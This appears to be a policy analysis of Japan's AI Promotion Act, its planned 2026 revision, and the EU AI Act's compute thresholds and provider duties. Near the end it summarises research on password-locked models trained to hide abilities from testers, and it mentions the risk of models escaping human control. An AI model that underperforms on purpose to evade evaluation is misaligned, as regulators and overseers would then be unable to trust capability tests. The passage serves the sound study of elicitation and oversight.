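The panel reasoned that penalties let a public authority force compliance but may hold back the field they apply to. Because penalties affect people's rights, legislators also need time to define exactly what they cover. Guidelines can change quickly and do less harm to innovation, but they depend on companies' goodwill. The panel saw a statute that states duties without penalties as a middle way, because it thought that writing a responsibility into law would itself discipline companies to some extent.

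The panel also wrote that Japanese companies are generally keen to comply with the law, so it worried that a new rule might deter them from research or new services that the rule did not forbid. This concern is plausible for a supermarket chain or a forty-person software company deciding whether to use AI at all, but less convincing for the few developers of the most powerful models, which have large legal departments. The panel itself noted that foreign companies provide most of the generative AI used in Japan, and it wanted any system to include them.

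The panel therefore concluded that the government should respect companies' autonomy and regulate by law only where it cannot expect voluntary efforts to deal with the problem. Where a law already covers a field, the panel said, officials should use that law first. Japanese policy has followed this test since.

The panel matched examples of AI risks with the main statutes that applied, to show how much existing law covered. The table gives a selection from AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会.

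| Risk | Example | Existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Unsuitable AI makes decisions on hiring or dismissal | Labour laws, Civil Code, data protection and anti-discrimination laws |
| Deepfakes | A fraudster imitates an acquaintance's voice on the telephone | Civil Code, Penal Code and others |
| Faulty products | A self-driving car malfunctions and hurts someone | Vehicle safety and product liability laws, among others |
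| Cyberattacks | A criminal uses generative AI to write a computer virus | Penal Code, law against unauthorised access |
| Loss of control | Humans can no longer control an AI with human-level general abilities | None |

Police had already used some of these laws in cases involving AI, including fake pornographic videos of celebrities, a computer virus, and a fraud that used an invented woman. But each row in the table shows only that some law covers the harm. In the cyberattack row, that law applies to the criminal, not to the laboratory that made the model.

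The panel left many of the most serious risks for later. It asked the ministries responsible for national security to consider what more to do about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found no law at all that covered loss of control. These risks are close to the ones singled out in the 2026 drafts, so the government knew about the gaps before it legislated. But it lacked a reason to think them urgent, or evidence that companies would not fill them voluntarily.

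Gathering such evidence was one of the few tasks for which the panel wanted a statute. The government needed to know how companies developed and used AI, and what caused serious incidents. It could learn neither without the companies' cooperation, so the panel recommended a legal basis for asking domestic and foreign companies for information. The panel also wanted safeguards against arbitrary use of that power, including due process and protection of business secrets.

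### What the AI Promotion Act contains

Parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, Japan lags in developing and using AI and many of its people are uneasy about the risks, so the law is meant to promote innovation while dealing with those risks.

Much of the Act organises the government. It creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, and requires an AI Basic Plan for national policy. It also spreads responsibility widely. In January 2025, the Cabinet Office explained a version of the bill to the government's legal drafting bureau in *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (内閣府, 2025). That version has separate articles on the responsibilities of the state, local authorities, research institutions, businesses that use AI, and citizens, but none of these singles out companies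 that train large models.

Two articles matter most to companies. Article 7 contains the non-binding duty to cooperate with national and local government measures. Article 16, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, sets out how the government can act. The state collects information on trends in AI development and use, and analyses cases in which improper purposes or methods have infringed people's rights and interests. Based on its findings, it gives companies and others "guidance, advice, information" and takes other necessary measures.

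If criminals used an AI laboratory's model to break into a Japanese hospital's network, officials could ask the laboratory under Article 16 what the model did, what tests found before its release and whether the laboratory had closed the criminals' accounts. They could also study the case, advise the laboratory to strengthen its safeguards and warn other hospitals. The Act provides no penalty if the laboratory does not reply or does not follow the advice.

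The government has weaker grounds to investigate before an attack has happened. The advisory panel had recommended investigations when serious harm had occurred or was likely to occur, but Article 16 mentions only infringements that have already occurred. Officials may still collect general information on trends, but that gives them little basis for asking a particular laboratory about a worrying test result.

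Article 2 of the Act's supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the law is working, in light of international developments and changes in society and the economy, and to take any necessary measures. The 2026 revision follows from that clause. It started about a year after the Act came fully into force, which is early for a Japanese statute but consistent with what parliament had agreed.

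### The guidelines and the Hiroshima Process

The more detailed advice for companies is in the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries, for communications and for industry, first published in April 2024. The guidelines set ten principles for everyone who develops, supplies or uses AI:

- a human-centred approach
- safety
- fairness
- privacy
- security
- transparency
- accountability
- education and literacy
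- fair competition
- innovation

They then add separate advice for developers, providers and users, which in the recruitment chain are the laboratory, the software company and the supermarket. The ministries call the result a "living document" and state goals instead of prescribing steps, so that companies can choose their own methods.

An update to Japan's AI guidelines for businesses is due in March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). It would cover robots and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The proposed measures include giving an agent as few permissions as possible and making sure someone can stop it when it behaves abnormally. Another group of experts has been revising the guidelines' list of risks since August 2026. It has moved from a list to a proposed classification, but the officials' papers for all three of its meetings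 have not been made public, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026).

For the most advanced systems, the guidelines incorporate the international agreement reached through the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, proposed the process at the G7 summit in May 2023, and the G7 leaders approved its results that December. These are mainly guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Under the principles, developers should find and deal with risks during development and before and after release. By May 2024, 49 countries and regions had joined a group supporting the process.

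Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 worked on a framework for companies to report voluntarily on how they apply the code. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary has asked the government to count reports under the Hiroshima Process towards any future legal duty, so at least one developer considers them similar enough to substitute for legally required ones.

Japan has therefore had standards for developers of powerful models since 2023, alongside its advice to people who use AI. An honest developer who followed these standards could behave much as it would under a statute. The government's problem was developers who did not follow them, or who did but would not show that they had.

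### What changed in 2026

A government panel of experts on AI strategy set up several working groups on 26 October 2026, including one to review the AI Promotion Act. According to its papers, the reason for the review was growing concern that misuse or unexpected behaviour of high-performance AI could seriously endanger people's lives and health. George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the review group. The other six members are two professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. Three of the members, Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, were the lead names on the 2024 outline and had also served on the panels that recommended guidelines in 2025.

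The minutes of the first meeting, on 28 October, record members' opinions without naming them. According to 日本時事新聞, one opinion was that the voluntary collection of information under Article 16 works in some respects but not others, and that the time may have come to require certain disclosures by law. Members also asked whether the government could demand a report when there was only a risk of harm, since Article 16 applies only once someone's rights have already been harmed.

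Three weeks later, the working group gave a more concrete reason in its draft outline. Some companies had not cooperated with a government inquiry under Article 16. As reported by 日本時事新聞, the outline does not name the companies or identify the inquiry, so it is unclear whether the companies were hiding a dangerous test result, protecting a trade secret or ignoring a request they had no duty to answer.

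This is thin evidence about safety but fairly strong evidence about the 2025 Act, because the panel had hoped that a legal duty would have some effect without a penalty. The panel's test allows regulation where the government cannot expect voluntary efforts to work, and some companies had declined a request for help. The 2024 outline had predicted something similar, though in an emergency.

Still, the refusals mainly support a duty to answer questions. The drafts also propose a duty to make models safe, which needs further justification, and the working group bases this on the limits of existing law. One member pointed out that no rules apply while a company is developing and experimenting with a model. The officials who prepared the second meeting, on 11 November, argued that criminal law and sector laws can deal with much of what users of AI do wrong, but that sector laws do not cover the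 companies that offer AI as a service.

It is unclear how far the bill would close the gap at the development stage. The officials left open which stages the law should regulate, from research and development to the supply of a service. The later outline places the new duties on those who supply AI services, so the duties might still not cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally.

Some of the companies concerned supported new rules. The working group invited six to give their views on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Google, and the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic Japan called developers' voluntary efforts, which include Anthropic's own, "insufficient" and supported clear rules and government oversight for frontier developers. This position commits Anthropic to little that is new, because it already has to meet European and Californian requirements and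 would prefer one evaluation and one report to satisfy every country. Google advised against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties on companies before they release their AI. The government has kept OpenAI's and Sakana AI's papers confidential.

Foreign law had also changed. The working group cites the duties that California and the EU now place on AI developers, and its officials gave members a comparison of the two jurisdictions' thresholds and fines. In 2024, Tonomura and colleagues feared that Japan would be the only major economy without such powers. EU rules have been enforceable since August 2026, so a company questioned by both EU and Japanese authorities has a clear reason to answer the EU first.

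Takaichi publicly committed to the revision on 9 November, when she told an international conference on AI security hosted by the French government that Japan would review "related systems including the AI Act", meaning the Promotion Act. The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported, in blunter terms than the official drafts, that the government wanted to be able to act against malicious companies that refused to talk to it, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The government's outline of 27 November presented the bill as a response to threats such as AI behaving in ways nobody intended, according to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which also cites Kyodo.

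### The members' cautions

Several members of the working group worried that the law would become too broad. One warned against using AI legislation to address every risk when data protection and sector laws could handle many of them. Another thought that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them, a narrower version of the advisory panel's concern in 2025. Members also feared that a law Japan could not enforce abroad would burden only domestic companies. SB Intuitions made the same point when it gave its views.

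However, members also raised the idea of emergency orders for cases that threaten public safety, and of direct penalties for dangerous conduct. They asked what to do about open-weight models whose developers can't be identified, a problem that duties on developers can't solve.

The officials answered the first set of worries by dividing AI into high-performance AI and all other AI, and risks into a few specified risks and all others. Of the four resulting combinations, they saw a strong need for hard law only for specified risks from high-performance AI. An employer's biased recruitment tool would stay under labour law even if it ran on a high-performance model, because bias is not a specified risk.

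The grid resembles the officials' scheme of May 2024, which also separated high-risk AI from the rest, but the two cover different risks. In 2024 the government was considering human rights, crime, product safety and national security, and the LDP volunteers' law would have opened with the protection of fundamental rights. The 2026 drafts deal with grave disruption to society from misuse or unexpected behaviour. A law this narrow is easier to defend against charges of overregulation, but it offers no new protection against the everyday harms that many of the 77% of Japanese people who wanted AI regulated probably had in mind.

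The working group's outline still states that regulating the development and use of AI as such is "not appropriate", and that the basic policy of promoting research and use to make Japan more competitive need not change. The working group would therefore punish companies for ignoring official demands, not for how they develop or use AI. The distinction is real, but a company that has a legal duty to make its model safe, and can be ordered to comply if it does not, may reasonably feel that the state is regulating its development of AI.

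Other parts of the government are still promoting AI. On 22 October a new council on AI and digital reform met at the prime minister's office, and the review of the AI Promotion Act was one of five items on its list. The others included work that AI might now do but the law reserves for licensed professions, and the legal effect of contracts that AI agents make. The government was also asking companies which regulations hindered them, 日本時事新聞 reports.

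The panel that created the working group had similar concerns. At the same meeting in October, it discussed what AI should do for public services, industry and daily life by 2030, and how far Japan still had to go. Only 8.9% of organisations in health and social care had adopted generative AI, and 12.4% in logistics and transport, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). With adoption this low, the government would find it hard to justify a safety law that covered hospitals and haulage firms, and the drafts do not cover them.

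## Deciding which models are covered

The Japanese drafts would put safety duties on high-performance AI, but the government has yet to decide what counts as high performance. The EU faced a similar problem in 2023, and its legislators combined a definition in words, a figure for training compute and a power for the European Commission to add individual models. The Commission later added a second, lower compute figure to help companies apply the definition.

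### The definition and the 10^23 mark

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. The definition applies whether the provider offers the model for download or sells access over the internet. The article mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data as a typical method. In this method, the model learns by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word, without needing hand-labelled data.

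Summaries of the Act sometimes confuse this definition with that of a general-purpose AI system. For example, dig.watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* describes general-purpose models as systems that may "serve a variety of purposes", a phrase from the system definition.

Words such as "significant" and "competently" leave a company unsure whether its model is covered. As a rough guide, legislators wrote in Recital 98 that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. In July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began, the Commission published guidelines with a test that is easier to apply. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

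The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as roughly the compute that developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, but the two match only loosely. By the rule of thumb that compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP only after about 17 trillion tokens, more than Meta used in 2024 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. If its developer stopped at one trillion tokens, the smaller model would need only 6 × 10^21 FLOP, far below the Commission's figure, although it might still fit recital 98.

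The guidelines treat the 10^23 FLOP threshold as indicative and allow exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model might be trained with 10^24 FLOP and produce text, yet fall outside the definition because it does one narrow job. An unusually versatile model could meet the definition with less than 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission enforces these rules, so a company that ignores the Commission's interpretation takes a risk.

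### The presumption at 10^25

The AI Act places a general-purpose model in its upper class, for models with systemic risk, if the model has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3 defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Under Article 51, evaluators should establish this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, but the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

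The legal condition is therefore capability, and compute is evidence of it. The provider of a model above the figure has to argue that it should be excluded, and the Commission has to justify including a model below it.

The table applies the figures to five invented text models and adds the 10^26 FLOP threshold that California uses, for scale.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Position under the EU figures | Above 10^26? |
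|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | Below the indicative mark | No |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | General-purpose | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | General-purpose | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to carry systemic risk | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Presumed to carry systemic risk | Yes |

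With 15 trillion training tokens, a model crosses 10^23 FLOP at about 1.1 billion parameters, 10^25 at 111 billion and 10^26 at 1.1 trillion. The fourth row is close to the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens with a reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That puts the model in the EU's upper class but well below California's threshold.

Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, the formula for training compute must use the number of parameters active for each token, not the total. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the total would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place V3 in the upper class. Using the active parameters gives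 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold.

Besides the first long training run, Recital 111 counts the computation spent on other ways of improving the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Laboratories now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model spent another 60% of the original compute in these ways, the total would rise from 6.3 × 10^24 to just over 10^25, and the law would presume systemic risk even though the number of parameters had not changed.

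The Commission's guidelines let a provider estimate compute from the model's design, as here, or from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × average share of that speed in use

Ten thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would need about 104 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The guidelines accept an estimate that the provider believes to be accurate to within 30%. This margin is generous to a provider just below the threshold, because a reported 9 × 10^24 operations could actually be 1.1 × 10^25.

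### A fixed figure and a moving frontier

Legislators could have changed the 10^25 threshold in the AI Omnibus, but it still stood in November 2026, when Japanese officials included it in a comparison of foreign laws described by 日本時事新聞. Epoch AI, a research group, counted more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025 in *Over 30 AI Models Have Been Trained at the Scale of GPT-4* (2025). In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

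Growth of this kind makes the figure a less reliable sign that a model meets the definition. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. It was then among the most advanced models, so the presumption fitted it well. In 2026 it is no longer one of them, but a new model of similar ability trained with as much compute would still exceed the figure.

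One remedy is a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning expected such a rule to catch a stable 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. A moving threshold fits Article 3 better than a fixed one, because the EU definition compares each model with the most advanced models. However, it tracks danger less well, because a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon does not become safer when a rival releases a stronger one. Raising the threshold with the frontier would therefore lift the duties attached to such models for no good reason.

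Raising the threshold would still make sense if tests found that models just above 10^25 FLOP could do little harm. The limited number of models a regulator has time to supervise is also a reason to raise it, but a larger budget for staff could solve that problem just as well.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The Article 52 procedure begins when the provider notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks. The guidelines call for providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run, so a laboratory planning a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP will often have to notify the Commission months before its model is finished.

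When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model should stay out of the upper class. It must show that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, even though it meets the condition. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the class.

A plausible candidate would be a model whose developer used an inefficient method and spent 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to match what others had achieved with a tenth of that. Benchmark results could show how far it trailed the leading models. But under the Act, the provider makes its arguments in the notification, and if it notifies before training, it has no results to show. It can offer only forecasts based on smaller versions, which predict a model's average error more reliably than whether it will acquire a particular skill. The provider will usually have a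 stronger case once the model exists, but the procedure seems designed for arguments made earlier.

The Commission can also place a model in the upper class by its own decision, including a model below 10^25. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
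- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
- results of capability tests, including how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

The annex presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The 70-billion-parameter model could meet that criterion if its developer sold access to enough recruitment firms, accountants and shops. The Commission would still have to consider the annex's whole list of criteria and find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. But the criterion lets the Commission cover a widely used model that no compute threshold would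 catch.

After a designation, the provider must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and it must give new, detailed and objective reasons. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if it meets a separate test.

Designation corrects the most obvious weakness of the compute presumption, but slowly. Somebody has to notice the model, gather evidence and persuade the Commission, and much of the best evidence appears only after release. DeepSeek, for example, reported that DeepSeek-V3 performed nearly as well as the leading models of the day with about a third of the threshold compute, and it published the weights immediately. If the EU's powers had been in force, designation could have imposed duties on DeepSeek, but too late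 to require it to test the model before publication.

### The Japanese grid

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has nothing similar, and FPF notes that it does not classify AI by risk or impact. The grid that the working group's officials proposed on 11 November 2026 would introduce such a classification. The table shows the grid's four combinations, as 日本時事新聞 reports them, with an illustrative case for each.

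| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI at or above the level | Strong need for binding law. A model finds a way into a hospital's network. | Existing laws and guidelines. A recruitment tool built on the same model ranks women lower than men. |
| AI below the level | Existing laws and guidelines. A weaker model helps a criminal to write a simple virus. | Existing laws and guidelines. A shop's small chatbot quotes the wrong price. |

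The EU scheme has no equivalent of the right-hand column. Once a model enters the upper class, its provider must address systemic risks in general, and recital 110 includes bias and disinformation among them.

The bottom-left cell is harder to defend than the others. A weaker model can also contribute to a cyberattack, a case the grid leaves to criminal law. This is reasonable if weaker models add little to what an attacker could find in a textbook. Whether they do depends on where the government sets the level and whether it later changes it.

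Under the principle in the outline of 18 November, the law would cover AI with capabilities that could play a core role (中核的な役割) in causing grave harm. 日本時事新聞 reports that the outline contains no performance figure.

The EU's "high-impact capabilities" test compares a model with the best models in existence, so some model always qualifies, even if none is dangerous. The Japanese test would cover any model that could play a core role in a grave attack, even one far behind the leaders, and would cover none if no model could. That seems better suited to a law about cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons.

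It is also harder to apply. An attack on a hospital might involve a language model that finds a flaw in the hospital's software, a free network scanner, stolen passwords from a criminal forum and a person who combines them. A strict reading of "core role" would cover the model only if the attack would have failed without it, while a looser reading would cover it if it did one of the difficult parts. Most of today's leading models might pass the looser test and few the strict one, so the choice of reading could matter more than any number officials later attach to it.

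An experiment could make the idea of a core role more precise. Suppose 40 people with ordinary computing skills try to break into a copy of a hospital network, half with the model and half without. If two succeed without it and 12 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate from 10% to 60%. A regulator could then define a core role as a rise above a certain size. The result would still depend on the people, the network and the time allowed, but everyone could see what the regulator had measured.

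### Specialised models and services

The working group is considering an exemption for AI services whose specifications make the risk small, for example because they serve one particular purpose. A service that only translates restaurant menus is an easy case, even if it runs on a very capable model. It is harder to judge how reliably a service is restricted to its purpose. A user may be able to get around the restriction if the supplier has merely instructed a general model to discuss only menus, whereas a small model trained only on menus has no other abilities to unlock.

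However, specialisation does not make every service safer. A tool that searches software for security flaws is specialised, but its purpose is close to the first item on the government's list. On a sensible reading, the outline would not exempt such a tool, because the exemption depends on low risk, and a specialised purpose is only an example of what might make the risk low.

The EU's approach has a gap for specialised models. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a US research organisation, released Evo 2, a model that analyses and generates DNA sequences. Its developers trained its 40 billion parameters on about 9.3 trillion units of DNA, which by the rule of thumb took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twenty times the Commission's compute threshold for general-purpose models. But Evo 2 probably falls outside the definition, because it works in one field and does not generate language, images or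 video. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but it applies only to general-purpose models.

Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. A less careful developer could build a similar model without excluding them, and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would probably not apply to it. The Japanese drafts do not require a model to be general, so they could cover a biological model capable of playing a core role in an attack, provided its supplier offered it as a service and the exemption for specialised services did not apply.

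### The undecided level

Under the Japanese government's outline of 27 November, the law would apply to companies that have a certain number of users in Japan and whose high-performance AI could cause grave incidents, according to IT之家. People who only use AI would not face penalties. The outline did not set the threshold, and officials are to work out the detailed criteria later.

Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports that the government would designate "specified service providers" by the size of their user base and the performance of their products, and that Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) would assess that performance. Faisal writes for a small technology site and does not link to the official text, so the account needs confirmation. It is plausible because the working group's outline would expand AISI's role, and the 2024 proposal by lawyers close to the ruling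 party also relied on designation.

Under designation, a Japanese provider would wait for an official decision, whereas an EU provider works out for itself that it has crossed a threshold and reports it. Once the decision came, the Japanese provider would have no doubt about its position, which would meet the working group's demand for predictable duties and clear criteria. However, the government would have to find the models, and a new one could be on sale for months before it designated the supplier.

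User numbers are a sensible measure of how much a service could disrupt daily life if it behaved unexpectedly, but they are an odd criterion to pair with a test of dangerous capability. They are a poor measure of the risk of misuse, because one determined attacker could do harm with a little-known service. At the working group's hearing, Google asked for safety standards that apply to every provider, whatever its size or country of origin and whether or not it publishes its weights. Google has an interest in seeing its smaller rivals regulated, but its argument is sound for the specified risks.

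The working group also wants Japanese rules to be compatible with foreign ones, which favours a compute threshold already used elsewhere. Officials presented its members with the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the 10^26 used by California and some other US states. A model like the largest Llama 3.1 would be above the EU threshold but below the US one. However, a member objected at the first meeting that the compute needed to reach a given capability will keep falling, so the government will also have to classify models by measuring what they can do.

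### Compute and measured capability

Compute is especially useful because a laboratory can estimate it before training begins, and an official can check the estimate against the size of the data centre and the length of the run. Since a model cannot be tested before it exists, a rule meant to apply during development needs to use compute, or something like it, at least at first.

Different people calculating a model's training compute will also get nearly the same result, and a small company can establish in minutes that its model is far below the threshold. Capability tests cost more, and people can disagree about which ones to use. It would be unreasonable to make a company that sells an eight-billion-parameter model commission a biological-weapons evaluation to prove that a law does not apply to it.

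The working group member's objection is nevertheless well founded. Developers keep finding better designs, better data and better training methods, so they need less compute for the same result. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the speed of this from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, the compute needed after *t* months would be

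C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/8)

A capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start would take 1.25 × 10^24 after two years, and its developer would no longer have to notify anyone. The estimate is uncertain, partly because Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which puts the two-year figure between about 4 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24. They measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for skill at breaking into networks may fall at a different rate. But even at the slowest rate in their range, the compute needed would be well below the EU threshold after two years.

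The second weakness is that training compute does not include computation at run time. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to produce one token, so the 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token and 7 × 10^13 FLOP for a short answer of 500 tokens. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer. On a hard problem, the same model might write 50,000 tokens of reasoning, which takes a hundred times as much computation, and it may then solve problems that it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute stays the same, so its status under Article 51 does not change.

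Training compute is still somewhat useful despite these weaknesses. A model with very high training compute is more likely to be dangerous than one with very little, and the largest developers continue to train the most capable models. But the weaknesses make a low figure poor evidence of safety, and it becomes poorer every year the threshold stays the same.

Testing directly measures the abilities that the law is meant to address, but a test can miss an ability that the model has. Testers may phrase the task badly, give the model too little time or leave out a tool that an attacker would use. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme version of this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform well only when a password appeared in the prompt, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. A tester without the password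 would have seen the weaker performance and concluded that the model lacked the ability.

Greenblatt and his co-authors then tried to recover the hidden ability by training the model further without the password. A few high-quality demonstrations of the task were often enough. That is encouraging for regulators, because it suggests that a thorough tester should train the model on the dangerous task, not merely ask it to perform. The method was less reliable without good demonstrations, which testers could lack if the model were more skilled than any human expert available to write them.

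The experiment used models researchers had deliberately locked, so it does not show how often ordinary models have hidden abilities. However, a law that relied on test scores would give developers a reason to prefer less thorough tests. If a high score brings reports, inspections and possible orders, a laboratory has little incentive to spend an extra month finding the prompt that doubles its model's success rate. Compute is harder to understate by accident, although a developer can still legitimately reduce the count by finding a more efficient method.

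A compute threshold can identify which models warrant an expensive test, early enough for the developer to prepare. The result can then determine whether the heavier duties apply, and a regulator can also order tests of smaller models that raise concern. The AI Act comes fairly close to this procedure with its presumption, rebuttal and designation, but it places a model in the upper class before testing rather than after. For a "core role" standard like Japan's, the test result would have to carry more weight, because compute alone cannot establish that a model plays a core role in an attack.

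AISI would then need to publish its test conditions along with the pass mark. If a model finds a working route into a test network in 2% of its attempts, a tester who lets it try once will almost always see it fail. With 100 independent attempts, the tester has an 87% chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker can make 100 attempts as easily as AISI can.

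## What providers of covered models must do

Every company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU has four duties under Article 53 of the AI Act, and a company whose model carries systemic risk has four more under Article 55. The Japanese drafts contain one broad duty, to make high-performance AI safe against the specified risks, along with duties to report to the government. The AI Act states its eight duties briefly, and the voluntary Code of Practice provides most of the detail about what a laboratory would do.

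### The EU's duties for all general-purpose models

Article 53 requires the provider to write technical documentation for the model and keep it up to date. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, how the provider trained and tested it, where the training data came from, and how much compute and energy the training used. The provider doesn't have to publish the documentation, but must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.

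Downstream providers get a shorter set of information. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the longest input it can take, and the type and origin of its training data.

From this, the forty-person software company in the recruitment example could learn whether the laboratory allows the model to be used for hiring and how long a CV it can read. The company might not learn that the model follows instructions in hidden text, because Annex XII has no entry for known weaknesses or test results. It would have to rely on the general requirement to explain the model's limitations, and the laboratory may withhold trade secrets. Providers that sign the Code's transparency chapter also promise to fill in a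 standard form, keep it for ten years after release, and normally answer a downstream provider's further questions within 14 days.

The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A 2019 directive lets anyone copy works for text and data analysis if they have lawful access to them, unless the copyright owner has reserved that right. The AI Act's legislators took this to cover the training of AI models. A newspaper can therefore keep its articles out of training data by putting a machine-readable notice on its website, and the provider's policy must include a way to find and respect such notices.

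The Code's copyright chapter makes this more specific. Signatories promise not to bypass paywalls when they collect text from the web, and to skip sites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent, large-scale infringers. They also promise to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists pages that automated programs should not copy. Finally, they promise to take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works and to give copyright owners somewhere to complain.

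According to Recital 106, a provider should follow this copyright policy wherever it trained the model. A laboratory that trained a model in Tokyo or California would have to respect European reservations of rights if it wanted to sell the model in Europe. A court might take a narrower view, because the recital is not binding by itself and copyright law normally applies only within its own territory.

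Finally, the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. The Commission's template, issued in July 2025, has sections for public datasets, licensed data, text collected from the web, data from users and synthetic data. The provider lists the top 10% of the web domains it collected from, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large laboratory that collected text from two million domains would therefore list 200,000 of them, while a small company with the same data would list 1,000.

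A novelist could use the summary to find out whether a laboratory had collected text from her publisher's website, but not whether it had copied her book, because the template does not require a list of works. The summary therefore gives individual authors a reason to ask questions more often than an answer. Legislators accepted this limit to protect trade secrets, and most readers would have little use for a list of every work in a trillion words of text.

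Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with all of this.

### The additional duties for systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties for models in the upper class. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm
- assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from its development, sale or use
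- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against intruders

The Article does not list the risks, define how much risk is too much, or specify which tests a model must pass. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the day after enforcement began, gives examples of the risks: incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, models that escape human control, manipulation that harms people, and damage to fundamental rights. Japan's specified risks are close to the first three. The Japanese drafts cover harmful manipulation and damage to fundamental rights only if the result is grave disruption to society.

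If an AI laboratory's model might help someone break into a hospital's network, Article 55 clearly requires the laboratory to conduct some form of test of the model's hacking ability and respond in some way to the result. The laboratory would look to the Code for what a sufficient test or response might be.

### How the Code's safety chapter works

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, copyright owners and others. Its Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models.

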